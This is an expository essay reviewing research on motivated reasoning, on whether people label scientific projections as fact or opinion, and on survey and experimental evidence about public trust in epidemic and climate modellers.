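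The wording of the question also affects how people rate claims. Mirny randomly gave people one of three scales. The borderline claims averaged 3.33, just on the subjective side of the midpoint, when people rated how objective they were, and 4.07 when people rated whether a fact-checking website could check them. Both averages are for claims that people had not encountered earlier in the experiment. Ratings of facts and opinions were also higher on the fact-checking scale, but by less. A modeller who wants people to treat a projection as a claim of fact might do better to explain how someone could check it than to insist that it is objective.

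Repetition also made claims seem more objective, but only slightly. After people had seen a claim three times, its average rating rose from 3.88 to 3.94.

A critic may be able to make a scientific claim look like an opinion just by answering back, without refuting anything. *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations* reports an online experiment about wearing masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which people read social media exchanges and rated how far an objectively true answer existed. Whether masks work is a question of fact even when people argue about it, yet the average rating was 6.18 among people who saw false information followed by a correction from experts, and 4.96 among those who also saw a rebuke of the experts. A second correction raised it only to 5.31, which was not a statistically significant recovery.

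### What changes once a claim counts as opinion

Speakers sometimes want their claims classed as opinion, because the label that downgrades a scientist's projection can also protect a commentator's claim from correction. Mirny recalls that when the television host Tucker Carlson faced a defamation suit, Fox News's lawyer argued that his comments "cannot reasonably be interpreted as facts". Facebook's policy of not fact-checking posts classed as opinion likewise let false claims about the climate circulate.

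Calling a claim an opinion also ties it more closely to the person who made it. Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, ran 13 experiments with 7,510 people. Participants saw a series of named faces, each usually paired with two facts and two opinions, and after a break tried to recall who had said what. They matched opinions to the right person more accurately than facts. Mirny and Spiller attribute this to opinions revealing more about the speaker. In support, they showed that the difference depended on how much the facts and opinions revealed about the people who stated them. Three of the 13 experiments found no difference.

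If the tendency to remember the sources of opinions better than those of facts extends to models, people who took the projected 510,000 deaths for Ferguson's opinion would be more likely to remember that the figure was his. People who took it for a fact might remember the number but forget where it came from.

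## Why unwelcome results face harder tests

The labelling surveys showed that people who call a true claim an opinion have mostly rejected it already. A critic can also accept that a projection is a claim of fact and then look for faults in it. Any model has some, such as the Imperial team's guess about how many households would comply with quarantine. A motivated critic raises them only when the result is unwelcome, while a fair critic would raise them whatever the result. Many psychologists explain this double standard by what people want to be true. Others reply that people may be reasoning correctly from different starting beliefs. The two explanations predict much of the same behaviour, so it takes an unusual experiment to separate them.

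### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Kunda (1990), whose *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. In Kunda's view, both goals influence which memories, rules and methods a person uses. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well academically may recall more of her successes than her failures and come up with a theory about why her personality suits her to study.

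Kunda thinks that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they reach it "only if they can muster up the evidence necessary to support it". They don't notice that they would have looked for different evidence if they had wanted a different conclusion. If she is right, a motivated critic of a model is usually sincere. The faults he has found may well be real, and he thinks he would have found them even if he had welcomed the results.

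In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan describe the double standard as two questions, an idea Gilovich introduced in 1991. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. Because nearly any claim has some support and hardly any evidence is beyond criticism, people can usually believe what they want to and seldom have to believe what they don't. A large simulation provides plenty of material for both answers. A reader who wants to reject CovidSim's output can nearly always find an input that looks doubtful, while a reader who likes the output can point to the census data.

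Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip. The psychologists had told some people that the strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. People waited longer before accepting the result when an unchanged strip meant bad news.

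Unwelcome arguments get more attention too. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

This extra effort can make people better critics. Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that sorted them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable a person's emotions are. Each student then tested a claim that everyone of one lability type in a study had died early. Each of four cards represented a person in that study, with their lability on one side and an early or late death on the other. The visible sides read low lability, high lability, early death and late death.

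Suppose the claim is that everybody with high lability died early. Only two cards could disprove it: the high-lability card, which might have a late death on the back, and the late-death card, which might have high lability on the back. Most people overlook the late-death card. Among students who had just read that their own type might die young, 11 of 24 picked the right pair, compared with 2 of the 20 whose own type was not under threat.

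An unwelcome result may therefore get a better test than a welcome one, and the person who dislikes a projection may be the first to find an error in it. His finding deserves attention despite his motive, though the motive is a reason to check whether he is as strict with results he likes.

### One method, two verdicts

The best-known experiment on the subject is about how people judge research methods. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave two invented studies of whether capital punishment deters murder to 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. One study concluded that it does and the other that it does not. One followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without capital punishment. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so the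 comparison of neighbouring states supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got a very similar pattern. The table gives the average ratings of how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8:

| Group | Study finding deterrence, 1979 | Study finding none, 1979 | Study finding deterrence, replication | Study finding none, replication |
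|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of capital punishment | 1.5 | −1.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents of capital punishment | −2.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Each study came with some criticism of its method. In Guess and Coppock's version, critics of the comparison between neighbouring states said that a different set of states might have given the opposite result. That objection is equally sensible whichever way the comparison came out.

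Lord and colleagues also reported that, after reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents less favourable, by 1.7. The same mixed evidence had apparently pushed the two sides further apart. If people generally responded like this, publishing a model's results could make disagreement worse.

This part of the work, which relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed, has not held up well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in such reports, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after the experiment has found any. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

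Guess and Coppock mainly object that the original experiment had no control group. Everyone read both studies, so nobody could tell what effect either one had. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side, supporters and opponents both shifted their views toward the evidence. People can evidently call a study poor and still learn from it, so someone who writes a hostile review of a projection may have changed their beliefs because of it.

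### Liberals and conservatives

In the United States, conservatives have the worse reputation for rejecting science, largely because of climate change. Washburn and Skitka, in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, tested whether they deserve it. Their 1,169 participants included 552 liberals and 472 conservatives. Each read about an invented study on immigration, gun control, carbon emissions, health-care reform, nuclear power, same-sex marriage or, as a neutral comparison, a skin cream. Washburn and Skitka presented the results in a table of four numbers, which they chose so that a quick look would give the wrong answer.

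Suppose emissions fell in 200 cities with strict standards and rose in 100, while they fell in 80 cities without such standards and rose in 20. Emissions fell in 67 per cent of the cities with strict standards and 80 per cent of those without, but at a glance the standards seem to work because 200 is by far the biggest number. A supporter of strict standards may accept that first impression, while an opponent has a reason to work out the percentages.

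People found the right answer roughly 55 per cent of the time when it suited them and 41 per cent when it didn't, an odds ratio of 1.71. Washburn and Skitka then explained the correct reading and asked people how much they agreed with it and how much they trusted the researchers. On a six-point scale of denial, conservatives scored 0.42 higher when the result suited liberals than when it suited conservatives, and liberals scored 0.30 higher when the result suited conservatives. The difference between the two groups is well within the margin of error, so which side looks more hostile to science probably depends a good deal on which subjects researchers ask about.

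The effect on denial was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation, and there was no significant effect for nuclear power, health care or skin cream. It is also harder to blame politics for the whole pattern because, when people read the tables, the advantage of a congenial answer was not detectably smaller for skin cream, a topic on which hardly anyone has a loyalty to defend. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between topics. But people may also expect medical researchers to produce creams that work and, without being biased, look again when a table seems to show otherwise.

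### When distrust is rational

This doubt dates back at least to the 1970s, when, Kunda recalls, critics thought they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without any motive, because people find some conclusions more plausible given what they already believe. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, attribute a modern version to Tappin, Pennycook and Rand. Political claims that people dislike also tend to be ones they did not expect. If a source might be unreliable, an unexpected claim from it is a good reason to trust it less. Someone who hears from a stranger that it is raining will probably believe it, but if the stranger says it is raining frogs, he will start to doubt the stranger. Even in Ditto and Lopez's experiment, a person who felt well had some reason to ask whether a test strip that indicated a deficiency had finished working.

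A worked example shows how far this can go. A modeller reports that some harm is coming, say a surge in hospital admissions. Let b be the probability, in a reader's view, that she would sound the alarm regardless of the truth. If she is not like that, she gets the answer right 90 per cent of the time. The probability of an alarm is then

P(alarm | harm) = b + 0.9 × (1 − b)

if the harm is coming, and

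P(alarm | no harm) = b + 0.1 × (1 − b)

if it isn't. For a reader who starts at even odds, Bayes' theorem makes the new probability of harm equal to the first of these numbers divided by the sum of both. If b is 0.1, they are 0.91 and 0.19, and the alarm raises his belief in the harm to 0.91/1.10, or about 83 per cent. If b is 0.8, they are 0.98 and 0.82, and his belief rises only to 0.98/1.80, or about 54 per cent. A trusting reader learns a lot from the alarm and a suspicious one learns almost nothing, even if neither cares how the matter turns out.

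Readers can also use the alarm to work out whether the modeller is biased. Suppose two of them start with b at 0.5 but disagree about the harm. The sceptic thinks it 10 per cent likely and the believer 90 per cent. If the modeller always sounds the alarm, the probability of hearing one was 1. If she is honest, an alarm is either a correct report of a real harm or a mistake. The sceptic would have expected one with probability

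0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

and the believer with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Each reader began by thinking bias and honesty equally likely, so the probability that she is biased becomes 1/(1 + 0.18), or about 85 per cent, for the sceptic, and 1/(1 + 0.82), or about 55 per cent, for the believer. The sceptic is more suspicious only because he thinks an honest modeller would seldom report this result, but to the believer it will look as if he calls her biased because he dislikes her conclusion.

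Both readers still become more worried. With b at 0.5, the probability of an alarm is 0.95 if the harm is coming and 0.55 if it isn't, so the sceptic's estimate of the chance of harm rises from 10 to 16 per cent and the believer's from 90 to 94. Guess and Coppock found a similar pattern, in which people on opposite sides rated the evidence very differently but changed their views in the same direction.

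But their disagreement about the modeller can spread to other subjects. Suppose she also warns of an unrelated harm, which both readers had thought 50 per cent likely. After her warning, the believer puts the probability at 62 per cent and the sceptic at 53.

The example assumes a lot of suspicion at the start. If the sceptic had begun with b at 0.05, he would have ended only 23 per cent sure that the modeller was biased. His conclusion also depends on his other starting beliefs. If his 10 per cent came from years of wishful thinking, Bayes' theorem will not correct it, and his distrust of the modeller will be partly wishful too.

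### An experiment with nothing to learn

To show that wishes matter apart from expectations, an experimenter needs a message that people would like or dislike but have no more reason to expect than its opposite. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, created such messages by tailoring them to each person's own guess.

In 2018 he asked about a thousand Americans a series of questions with numerical answers. One question gave the rate of murders and manslaughters in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million Americans, and asked for the rate in 2016. People had to give their median guess, a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Someone who guessed 50 then saw a message that the true answer was greater than 50, or one that it was less. A computer randomly chose whether the message came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which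 was always wrong. She had to say how likely it was that the message came from True News, and a more accurate answer improved her chance of winning $10.

She should learn nothing about the source from being told "greater". True News sends that message if the answer is above 50, which by her own account has a probability of one half. Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50, which also has a probability of one half. So

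P(True | greater) / P(Fake | greater) = P(True) / P(Fake) × 0.5 / 0.5,

and her opinion of the source should stay where it was. The same goes for "less". Strong prior beliefs make no difference, because they have already gone into the guess. A Republican who is sure that crime soared under Obama will guess a high number, and should then be no more surprised to hear that the answer is below it than above it.

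People thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that did not, roughly 62 per cent against 53 (the standard error of the gap was 0.6 points). The gap was significant on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and it was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people and confirmed the result.

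On the political topics, people also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points, because Fake News always told them that the answer lay further in the direction in which they were already wrong. If someone had guessed too high because she wanted the number to be high, Fake News told her it was even higher, and she would prefer that message to the true one.

Thaler let half of the participants guess again, and they changed their guesses more readily in their party's favour. This is evidence against the possibility that they had sided with their party without meaning it, as Graham and Yair suspect that survey respondents do. Someone who had already given the party line and learned nothing from the message would have had no reason to change their guess in this way.

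People might also have ignored the definition of Fake News and assumed that it was hostile to their party, just as the sceptic suspected the modeller. Thaler argues that such people would have learned more from friendly messages than from hostile ones, even after accounting for how much they trusted each. He found no such difference, but he concedes that the data are too imprecise to show that nobody thought this way.

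This is good evidence that wanting something to be true makes people trust whoever says it, but the effect is moderate. Thaler also lists eight earlier experiments with a different design, in which people received partly informative good or bad news. Three found that people learned more from the good news, and five did not. His own participants were workers on an online platform who leaned Democratic. They judged one-line messages with no method to inspect, whereas a modelling paper gives readers many more places to apply a double standard. They spent about 15 seconds on each message whether or not they liked it, so he observed biased trust without the longer scrutiny that Edwards and Smith describe.

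### Weak evidence and difficult subjects

The Bayesian account explains why people are strict with unwelcome evidence better than it explains why they are lenient with welcome evidence. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025), a University of British Columbia dissertation, reports four studies in which people counted weak material, such as anecdotes or one non-expert's opinion, as evidence when it favoured what they wanted to believe.

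A defender of the Bayesian account could answer that people seem more reliable when they say what we already have good reason to think, much as the believer kept more of his trust in the modeller. That may be part of the explanation. But one anecdote is weak evidence even from an honest person, and whether it counts as evidence at all shouldn't depend on which conclusion it supports.

Jettinghoff also disputes the idea that people have to hide their bias from themselves. Many of his participants approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals guide their factual beliefs alongside accuracy. Only participants who approved of social and emotional bias showed signs of a self-serving bias. But even those who said that evidence alone should decide were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral reason to.

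A critic who learns that he has been harder on one model than another may defend this by saying that a projection deserves a tougher test if politicians could use it to justify something wrong. He has a point if he means that politicians should have more evidence before they act, since some mistakes do more harm than others, but the harm that could come from acting on a projection doesn't affect whether it is true.

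Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, tested whether clever or well-educated people are fairer. They gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and Britain a 16-item quiz, mostly about immigration, climate change, inequality and a topic they called science, which covered public health and scientific controversies. On each topic, half of the correct answers suited one side and half suited the other. The average score was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. People scored 18 percentage points higher on questions where the correct answer suited their views than on questions where it did not.

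People with more education or higher scores on a reasoning test did better, even when the correct answer went against their views. But on average, neither advantage reliably narrowed the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers, and the results varied widely by topic. Each step up a five-step scale of education widened the gap by about 4 points on science but narrowed it by about 4.5 points on immigration. Cefala and colleagues suspect that views on science matter more to the identity of people with high cognitive ability, which would give them more to defend. Earlier work by Dan Kahan suggested that people who are good with numbers are more prone to motivated reasoning. Cefala and colleagues cite a 2021 replication attempt by Persson and others as a reason to be cautious about that finding, and their own results don't support a general rule in either direction.

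They also propose that people reason in a more motivated way about harder subjects. Angelucci and Prat, who used a much easier quiz, estimated the effect at around 2 points. The idea is plausible, because people who know the answer have less room to choose the one they prefer. If it is right, modellers' work would be especially prone to motivated reasoning, since few outsiders can check it. But the two quizzes differed in more than difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

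Cefala and colleagues also allow that the 18 points may reflect biased prior beliefs as well as biased preferences, and they take no position on how much each contributes. A person who mistakenly believes that a fifth of Britain's population is Muslim will get the same question wrong as someone who wants to believe it. Thaler's smaller figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of wishes alone.

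Cefala and colleagues then repeated the quiz with a hint for each question, and told people that each hint had a 75 per cent chance of being right. Anyone who always followed the hints could expect to get 12 of the 16 items right. But people changed only 31 per cent of the answers that a hint contradicted, and the average score rose from 8.1 to 9.3. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to give up an answer that suited their views than one that didn't, so most of their reluctance had little to do with which side the answer favoured. Among people who had overestimated their scores, the most overconfident changed the fewest answers. Some of the resistance that modellers put down to politics may be ordinary stubbornness.

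### The reversed-result test

Asking whether a critic would accept the same method if it had given the opposite answer helps to show whether his standard depends on the result. The question rests on a norm of science that the sociologist Robert Merton called universalism, which MacCoun (1998) summarises as the requirement that people judge scientific work by impersonal criteria. Lord and colleagues in effect put this question to groups of students, and the groups gave different verdicts on the same methods.

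A critic's claim that he would have accepted the opposite result is weak evidence, because he may be mistaken about himself. Lilley and Wheaton surveyed 2,000 Americans on issues such as climate change, taxes and policing. Some people gave their views after learning a true fact, for example that according to NASA, 19 of the past 20 years were the hottest on record. Others said what they would think if they learned that fact. The second group said the fact would change their views, but the people who actually learned it held much the same views as a control group that had heard nothing. This failure to respond was greatest when the fact was politically unwelcome. The experiment may exaggerate the bias, because people who considered several hypothetical figures in a row may have felt that they ought to vary their answers.

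One way to check whether a critic is consistent is to compare the models he rejects with those he cites. Suppose he rejects Imperial College's projections of deaths under lockdown because nobody could know how far people would comply. If he has also cited a model in which voluntary caution would have ended the epidemic without a lockdown, he has relied on a guess about the same sort of behaviour. A supporter of lockdown who accepted the Imperial projections but dismissed the other model as guesswork would be equally inconsistent.

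Where no real case exists, critics and supporters can say which method they would accept before anyone runs the model. Kunda reports that telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if they were told before seeing the information. In Lilley and Wheaton's experiment, people who had said how they would respond to a fact mostly responded that way when they later learned it was true. But they were almost as biased as everyone else on a closely related question, and much of the benefit had gone a week later. Anyone who makes such a commitment should therefore name the particular output and say what they would conclude from a high figure and from a low one.

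A critic can fail the test without being biased. Suppose the modeller in the worked example had reported that no harm was coming. Someone who always predicts harm would never say that, so the sceptic could be sure she was honest, and his estimate of the harm would fall from 10 per cent to about 1. Given his suspicions, he would be right to accept this reassuring result and distrust the alarming one. Many people reason this way about drug companies' trials, doubting those that find the drug works and believing those that find it doesn't.

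A critic who admits to treating the two results differently should therefore explain why he is suspicious. He may be able to cite the modeller's past false alarms, or a setting that could only push the result upwards, and other people can check those reasons. But if his only evidence of her bias is that she reported the harm, his case depends entirely on his belief that the harm was unlikely, so he needs to defend that belief.

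Even a plainly biased critic may be right about the model. The students who feared an early death had a motive to reject the claim, and they chose the right cards more often than the students with nothing to fear. CovidSim left out care homes at first. Anyone who pointed that out deserved to be told how much the omission changed the projected deaths, even if they would not have mentioned it had the projection been lower.

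## What surveys show about trust in climate modellers

The worked example of the modeller and her alarm depended heavily on how likely a reader thought she was to sound it whatever the truth. Hardly anyone can check a climate model's code, so people who doubt its output often judge the modellers instead. If they decide that modellers report whatever helps their careers or their party, they will take a projection of warming mostly as evidence about the modellers rather than the climate, and may call it an opinion. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people see climate scientists this way, but pollsters seldom seem to ask about the models themselves.

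### Careers, politics and evidence

Pew Research Center asked some of the most detailed questions about scientists' motives in a survey of 1,534 American adults in May and June 2016, reported that year in *The Politics of Climate*. Pew asked how often various things influence the findings of climate research. The table gives the shares who answered "most of the time". The figures for all adults come from the report's chapter *Public views on climate change and climate scientists*.

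| Influence on findings | All adults | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best available evidence | 32% | 9% | 55% |
| Scientists' desire to advance their careers | 36% | 57% | 16% |
| Scientists' own political leanings | 27% | 54% | 11% |

People could say that evidence and careers both influence findings most of the time, so the rows are not mutually exclusive. The two groups also look closer when the "some of the time" answers are included. Among liberal Democrats, the group most friendly to climate scientists, 54 per cent said that careers influence findings some of the time, and the same share said this of politics. With the "most of the time" answers included, about two-thirds or more of them thought that each motive at least sometimes affects what scientists find.

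Most conservative Republicans thought evidence played some role in climate findings. Besides the 9 per cent in the table, 54 per cent said that the best evidence influences findings some of the time. The 35 per cent who said that it seldom or never does, compared with 14 per cent of other Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats, were the only ones who came close to treating climate findings as pure opinion, according to Pew Research Center's *Conservative Republicans especially skeptical of climate scientists' research and understanding*. Yet 48 per cent of conservative Republicans wanted climate scientists to have a major role in climate policy, which is hard to reconcile with believing that those scientists invent their findings.

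The parties differed much less over scientists in general. About three-quarters of adults were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public interest, and the political groups gave similar answers. In an email quoted in Collins's *There Are Partisan Divides Not Just on Climate*, Cary Funk of Pew concluded that the political differences were largely about climate scientists in particular.

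That contrast is probably real but smaller than it looks. Pew asked about the public interest in one case and about influences on findings in the other, and a person can think that scientists mean well but still suspect that their politics influence their findings. Later research also found a wider gap. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which American conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did across a broad range of fields.

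Outside the United States, people on average trust climate scientists only slightly less than scientists in general. In a survey of nearly 70,000 people in 68 countries, climate scientists scored 3.5 out of 5 for trust and scientists in general scored 3.62, according to Scimex's *Most people trust climate scientists less than other scientists but not everywhere*. Six countries, most notably China, went against this trend. Columbia University's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* summarises a separate 26-country study, which found that people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did, and that the gap was widest in richer democracies and English-speaking countries. Something about politics in those countries, rather than climate modelling itself, must explain much of the American pattern.

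### Since 2016

More recent American figures, in Pew Research Center's *Americans continue to have doubts about climate scientists' understanding of climate change* (2023), come from 8,842 adults who answered in September and October of that year. Pew had asked the same questions before. These are the shares who said that climate scientists understand each subject "very well":

| Subject | 2016 | 2021 | 2023 |
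|---|---|---|---|
| Whether climate change is occurring | 33% | 37% | 32% |
| What causes it | 28% | 28% | 24% |
| The best ways to address it | 19% | 18% | 13% |

In 2023, 41 per cent of Democrats but only 7 per cent of Republicans said that climate scientists understand the causes of climate change very well. Confidence rose with education among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans. Among Democrats with a postgraduate degree, 72 per cent said that scientists understand very well whether climate change is occurring, against 36 per cent of those with no more than a high school education. For Republicans the figures were 13 and 10 per cent. The 2016 survey found a similar pattern when it used a quiz to measure general science knowledge. This suggests that Republicans did not distrust climate scientists mainly because they knew little science, since those who knew more did not trust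 them much more.

These questions are about competence, so they can't show whether suspicion of scientists' careers and politics has grown. Distrust seems to have changed little. In 2016, 22 per cent of adults had little or no trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. Pew Research Center's *Why Some Americans Do Not See Urgency on Climate Change* (2023) reports a figure of 23 per cent from a 2022 survey with slightly different wording.

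In 2009, hackers released more than a thousand emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics used them to question the scientists' honesty. According to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, 72 per cent of Americans trusted scientists' statements about the environment at least moderately in 2006, and 74 per cent did in 2020. The scandal apparently did not lower the national average, though an average can stay the same while the parties diverge.

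The newest evidence comes from Britain, where 63 per cent of people have high trust in scientists, according to Duffy, Cohen and Morini's *Trust in scientists* (2026). Only about half trust climate scientists, according to BusinessGreen's *Survey*, and King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) reports that climate researchers face the widest political divide of any field. Duffy, Cohen and Morini think trust depends less on whether people consider scientists expert than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'* reports that 32 per cent of supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK felt this, compared with 50 per cent of Conservatives, 60 per cent of Labour supporters and 71 per cent of Greens.

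If they are right, showing a Reform voter that a climate model's makers are clever and well qualified answers a question he wasn't asking.

### Warming, scientists and models

Climate scepticism in a poll can mean three things. People may doubt that the Earth has warmed, which is a matter of measurement. They may doubt the people who study the warming, or doubt that a computer program can work out the temperature in 2100. The surveys above are about the scientists, and others are about the warming.

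The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment* (2025) is of the second kind. Its interviewers spoke by telephone to 700 American adults in November and December 2025 and asked whether there is solid evidence that average temperatures have risen over the past four decades. A record 77 per cent said yes, including 94 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. The margin of error is five points for the whole sample and larger for each party. Only 2.5 per cent of the people called took part, so the record may partly reflect who responded.

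The interviewers asked the 13 per cent who said no for their main reason. About a third cited their own observations and a quarter cited natural cycles. One in ten mentioned a lack of evidence, 9 per cent said that the evidence disproves warming, 6 per cent blamed the media and 1 per cent gave political reasons. None of the researchers' categories for these answers refers to models or scientists' motives. But this group contained only about 90 people, and they were explaining why they doubted a temperature record. Someone who rejects a projection for 2100 may have different reasons, which temperature measurements cannot address.

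Republicans in particular seem to separate the question of whether the Earth has warmed from the question of whether scientists understand why. About half accepted in 2025 that it has warmed, but in a 2023 Pew survey only 7 per cent said scientists understand the causes very well. The exact size of the difference means little, because the two surveys used different methods and "very well" is a demanding standard. Still, using a poll about warming to measure trust in climate models will probably overstate that trust, because a person can believe every temperature reading since 1980 and think the forecasts are guesswork.

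A Florida woman interviewed by Pew in 2023 said nobody knows whether major climate change is coming: "It's kind of just guessing and theories". This is only one person's remark, but it is closer to a judgement about a model's output than the percentages in these polls are.

### Does perceived politics cause distrust?

Surveys can't easily distinguish people who distrust scientists' results because they think scientists are political from people who rejected the results first and then concluded that only politics could explain them.

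For *The belief that politics drive scientific research* (2021), McLaughlin, Mewhirter and Sanders asked 12,037 Americans in August and September 2020 how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that "a lot of research conducted by scientists is driven by their political motives". The paper reports that 31 per cent agreed, 21 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent were in the middle, but doesn't account for the remaining fifth or so of the sample. People also rated how safe they would feel doing seven ordinary things during the pandemic, such as shopping for groceries or eating in a restaurant, and the researchers turned the answers into a score for perceived risk.

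After allowing for party, approval of Donald Trump, trust in government and other factors, McLaughlin and her colleagues estimated a risk score of 4.7 out of 10 for people who completely agreed that politics drives research, and 6.2 for people who completely disagreed. The belief was only weakly related to confidence in the people who run science (the correlation was 0.22). So it seems to be a separate judgement, and a person can admire scientists as a profession while suspecting that their findings are slanted. McLaughlin and her colleagues call the link between the belief and the risk score an "impact", but their survey can't establish that, because the influence could run the other way. Someone who already felt safe in restaurants in 2020 had an obvious reason to suspect the motives of scientists who warned against them.

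An experiment can do better because the researcher decides who learns about the politics. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) examines the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In summer 2021, Zhang showed about half of 4,260 Americans a summary and screenshot of the endorsement, while the others read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone also read that *Nature* is among the most prestigious journals in the world, then answered questions about the journal, scientists and the climate.

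The table shows how seeing the endorsement affected people who had said they preferred Trump or Biden. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers differ, so 0.85 is a large change and 0.05 is hardly noticeable.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
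| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| Nearly all climate scientists agree that humans cause climate change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Humans cause climate change | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The first four effects on Trump supporters were statistically significant. Among Biden supporters, only the first was.

Some of this could be expressive responding, with Trump supporters marking *Nature* down to show their annoyance. So Zhang also offered people articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, while the Delta variant was spreading fast. They could choose articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (an American hospital group), news websites, any combination of these, or none. People who only wanted to make a point had less reason to turn down information about their own health. The share of Trump supporters who asked for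 the *Nature* article was still lower with the endorsement, at about 23 per cent, than without it, at 37 per cent.

Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. Zhang takes this to suggest that people were learning something about the journal. If the message had only put them in a partisan mood, it should have affected both groups about equally. On this reading, they behaved rather like the sceptic who used the modeller's unexpected message to revise his view of the modeller.

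*Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' opinion of the journal's expertise even more than their opinion of its fairness. It is not clear that this was the right conclusion, since an endorsement is decent evidence only of the editors' political preference. Trump supporters could reply that editors who misjudge a president may misjudge other things. But the editors who write an endorsement don't produce the data in the papers they publish, and the endorsement had no effect on how well the vaccines worked.

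The last two rows matter most for climate models. Zhang showed people a statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, credited it to *Nature*, and reminded the first group of the endorsement. Trump supporters' beliefs barely changed. The estimates are imprecise enough to allow for an effect about as large as the one on trust in US scientists, but not one close to the drop in trust in the journal. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, so the reputation of one more source made little difference. The effect might be larger for a new projection from an unfamiliar team, since people would have less other information to judge it by, but Zhang didn't test that.

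The experiment also did not include a journal that endorsed Trump. Experiments on motivated reasoning give good reason to suspect that Biden supporters would have reacted just as strongly against one. The endorsement failed to produce any detectable change in people's views of which candidate would handle the pandemic better.

Scientists may lose less trust by backing a policy than by backing a candidate. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists who advocated policies lost little or no credibility. But Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that climate change required new policies or changes in their own behaviour. *Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a large American experiment on trust in climate scientists, mentions this result as one of the few that exist.

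### Attempts to raise trust

The experiment in that plan is a megastudy, in which researchers test many treatments at once on one large sample, with the same control group and questions. The organisers invited proposals for short texts or conversations that might raise trust in climate scientists, and chose 20 from more than a hundred. People in the control group read about neckties, baseball or dancing. The organisers had collected no data when they registered the plan in April 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

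Their main measure has four parts: competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. Each part averages three ratings from 0 to 100, such as how honest most climate scientists are, or how willing they are to be transparent, as Strengthening Trust in Climate Scientists Megastudy's *Research Design* sets out. The trust score is then

trust = (competence + integrity + benevolence + openness) / 4.

This measure is useful here because it separates two complaints that people often confuse. A critic who thinks modellers are honest but not up to the task will rate them low on competence, while one who thinks they are clever partisans will rate them low on integrity. The organisers plan to report the parts of the measure separately. They will also ask participants to divide real money between themselves and the American Meteorological Society, and a week later will question the groups that received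 the five strongest treatments again.

One text, an edited news article about how well old climate models predicted global warming despite some flaws, comes close to testing trust in models. Others cover peer review, agreement among scientists, former sceptics who changed their minds, and companies that use climate projections. In three of the treatments, people talk to a chatbot. But none of the twelve ratings measures whether people find a projection believable, so even a successful text could improve their opinion of modellers without making them trust the models' output more.

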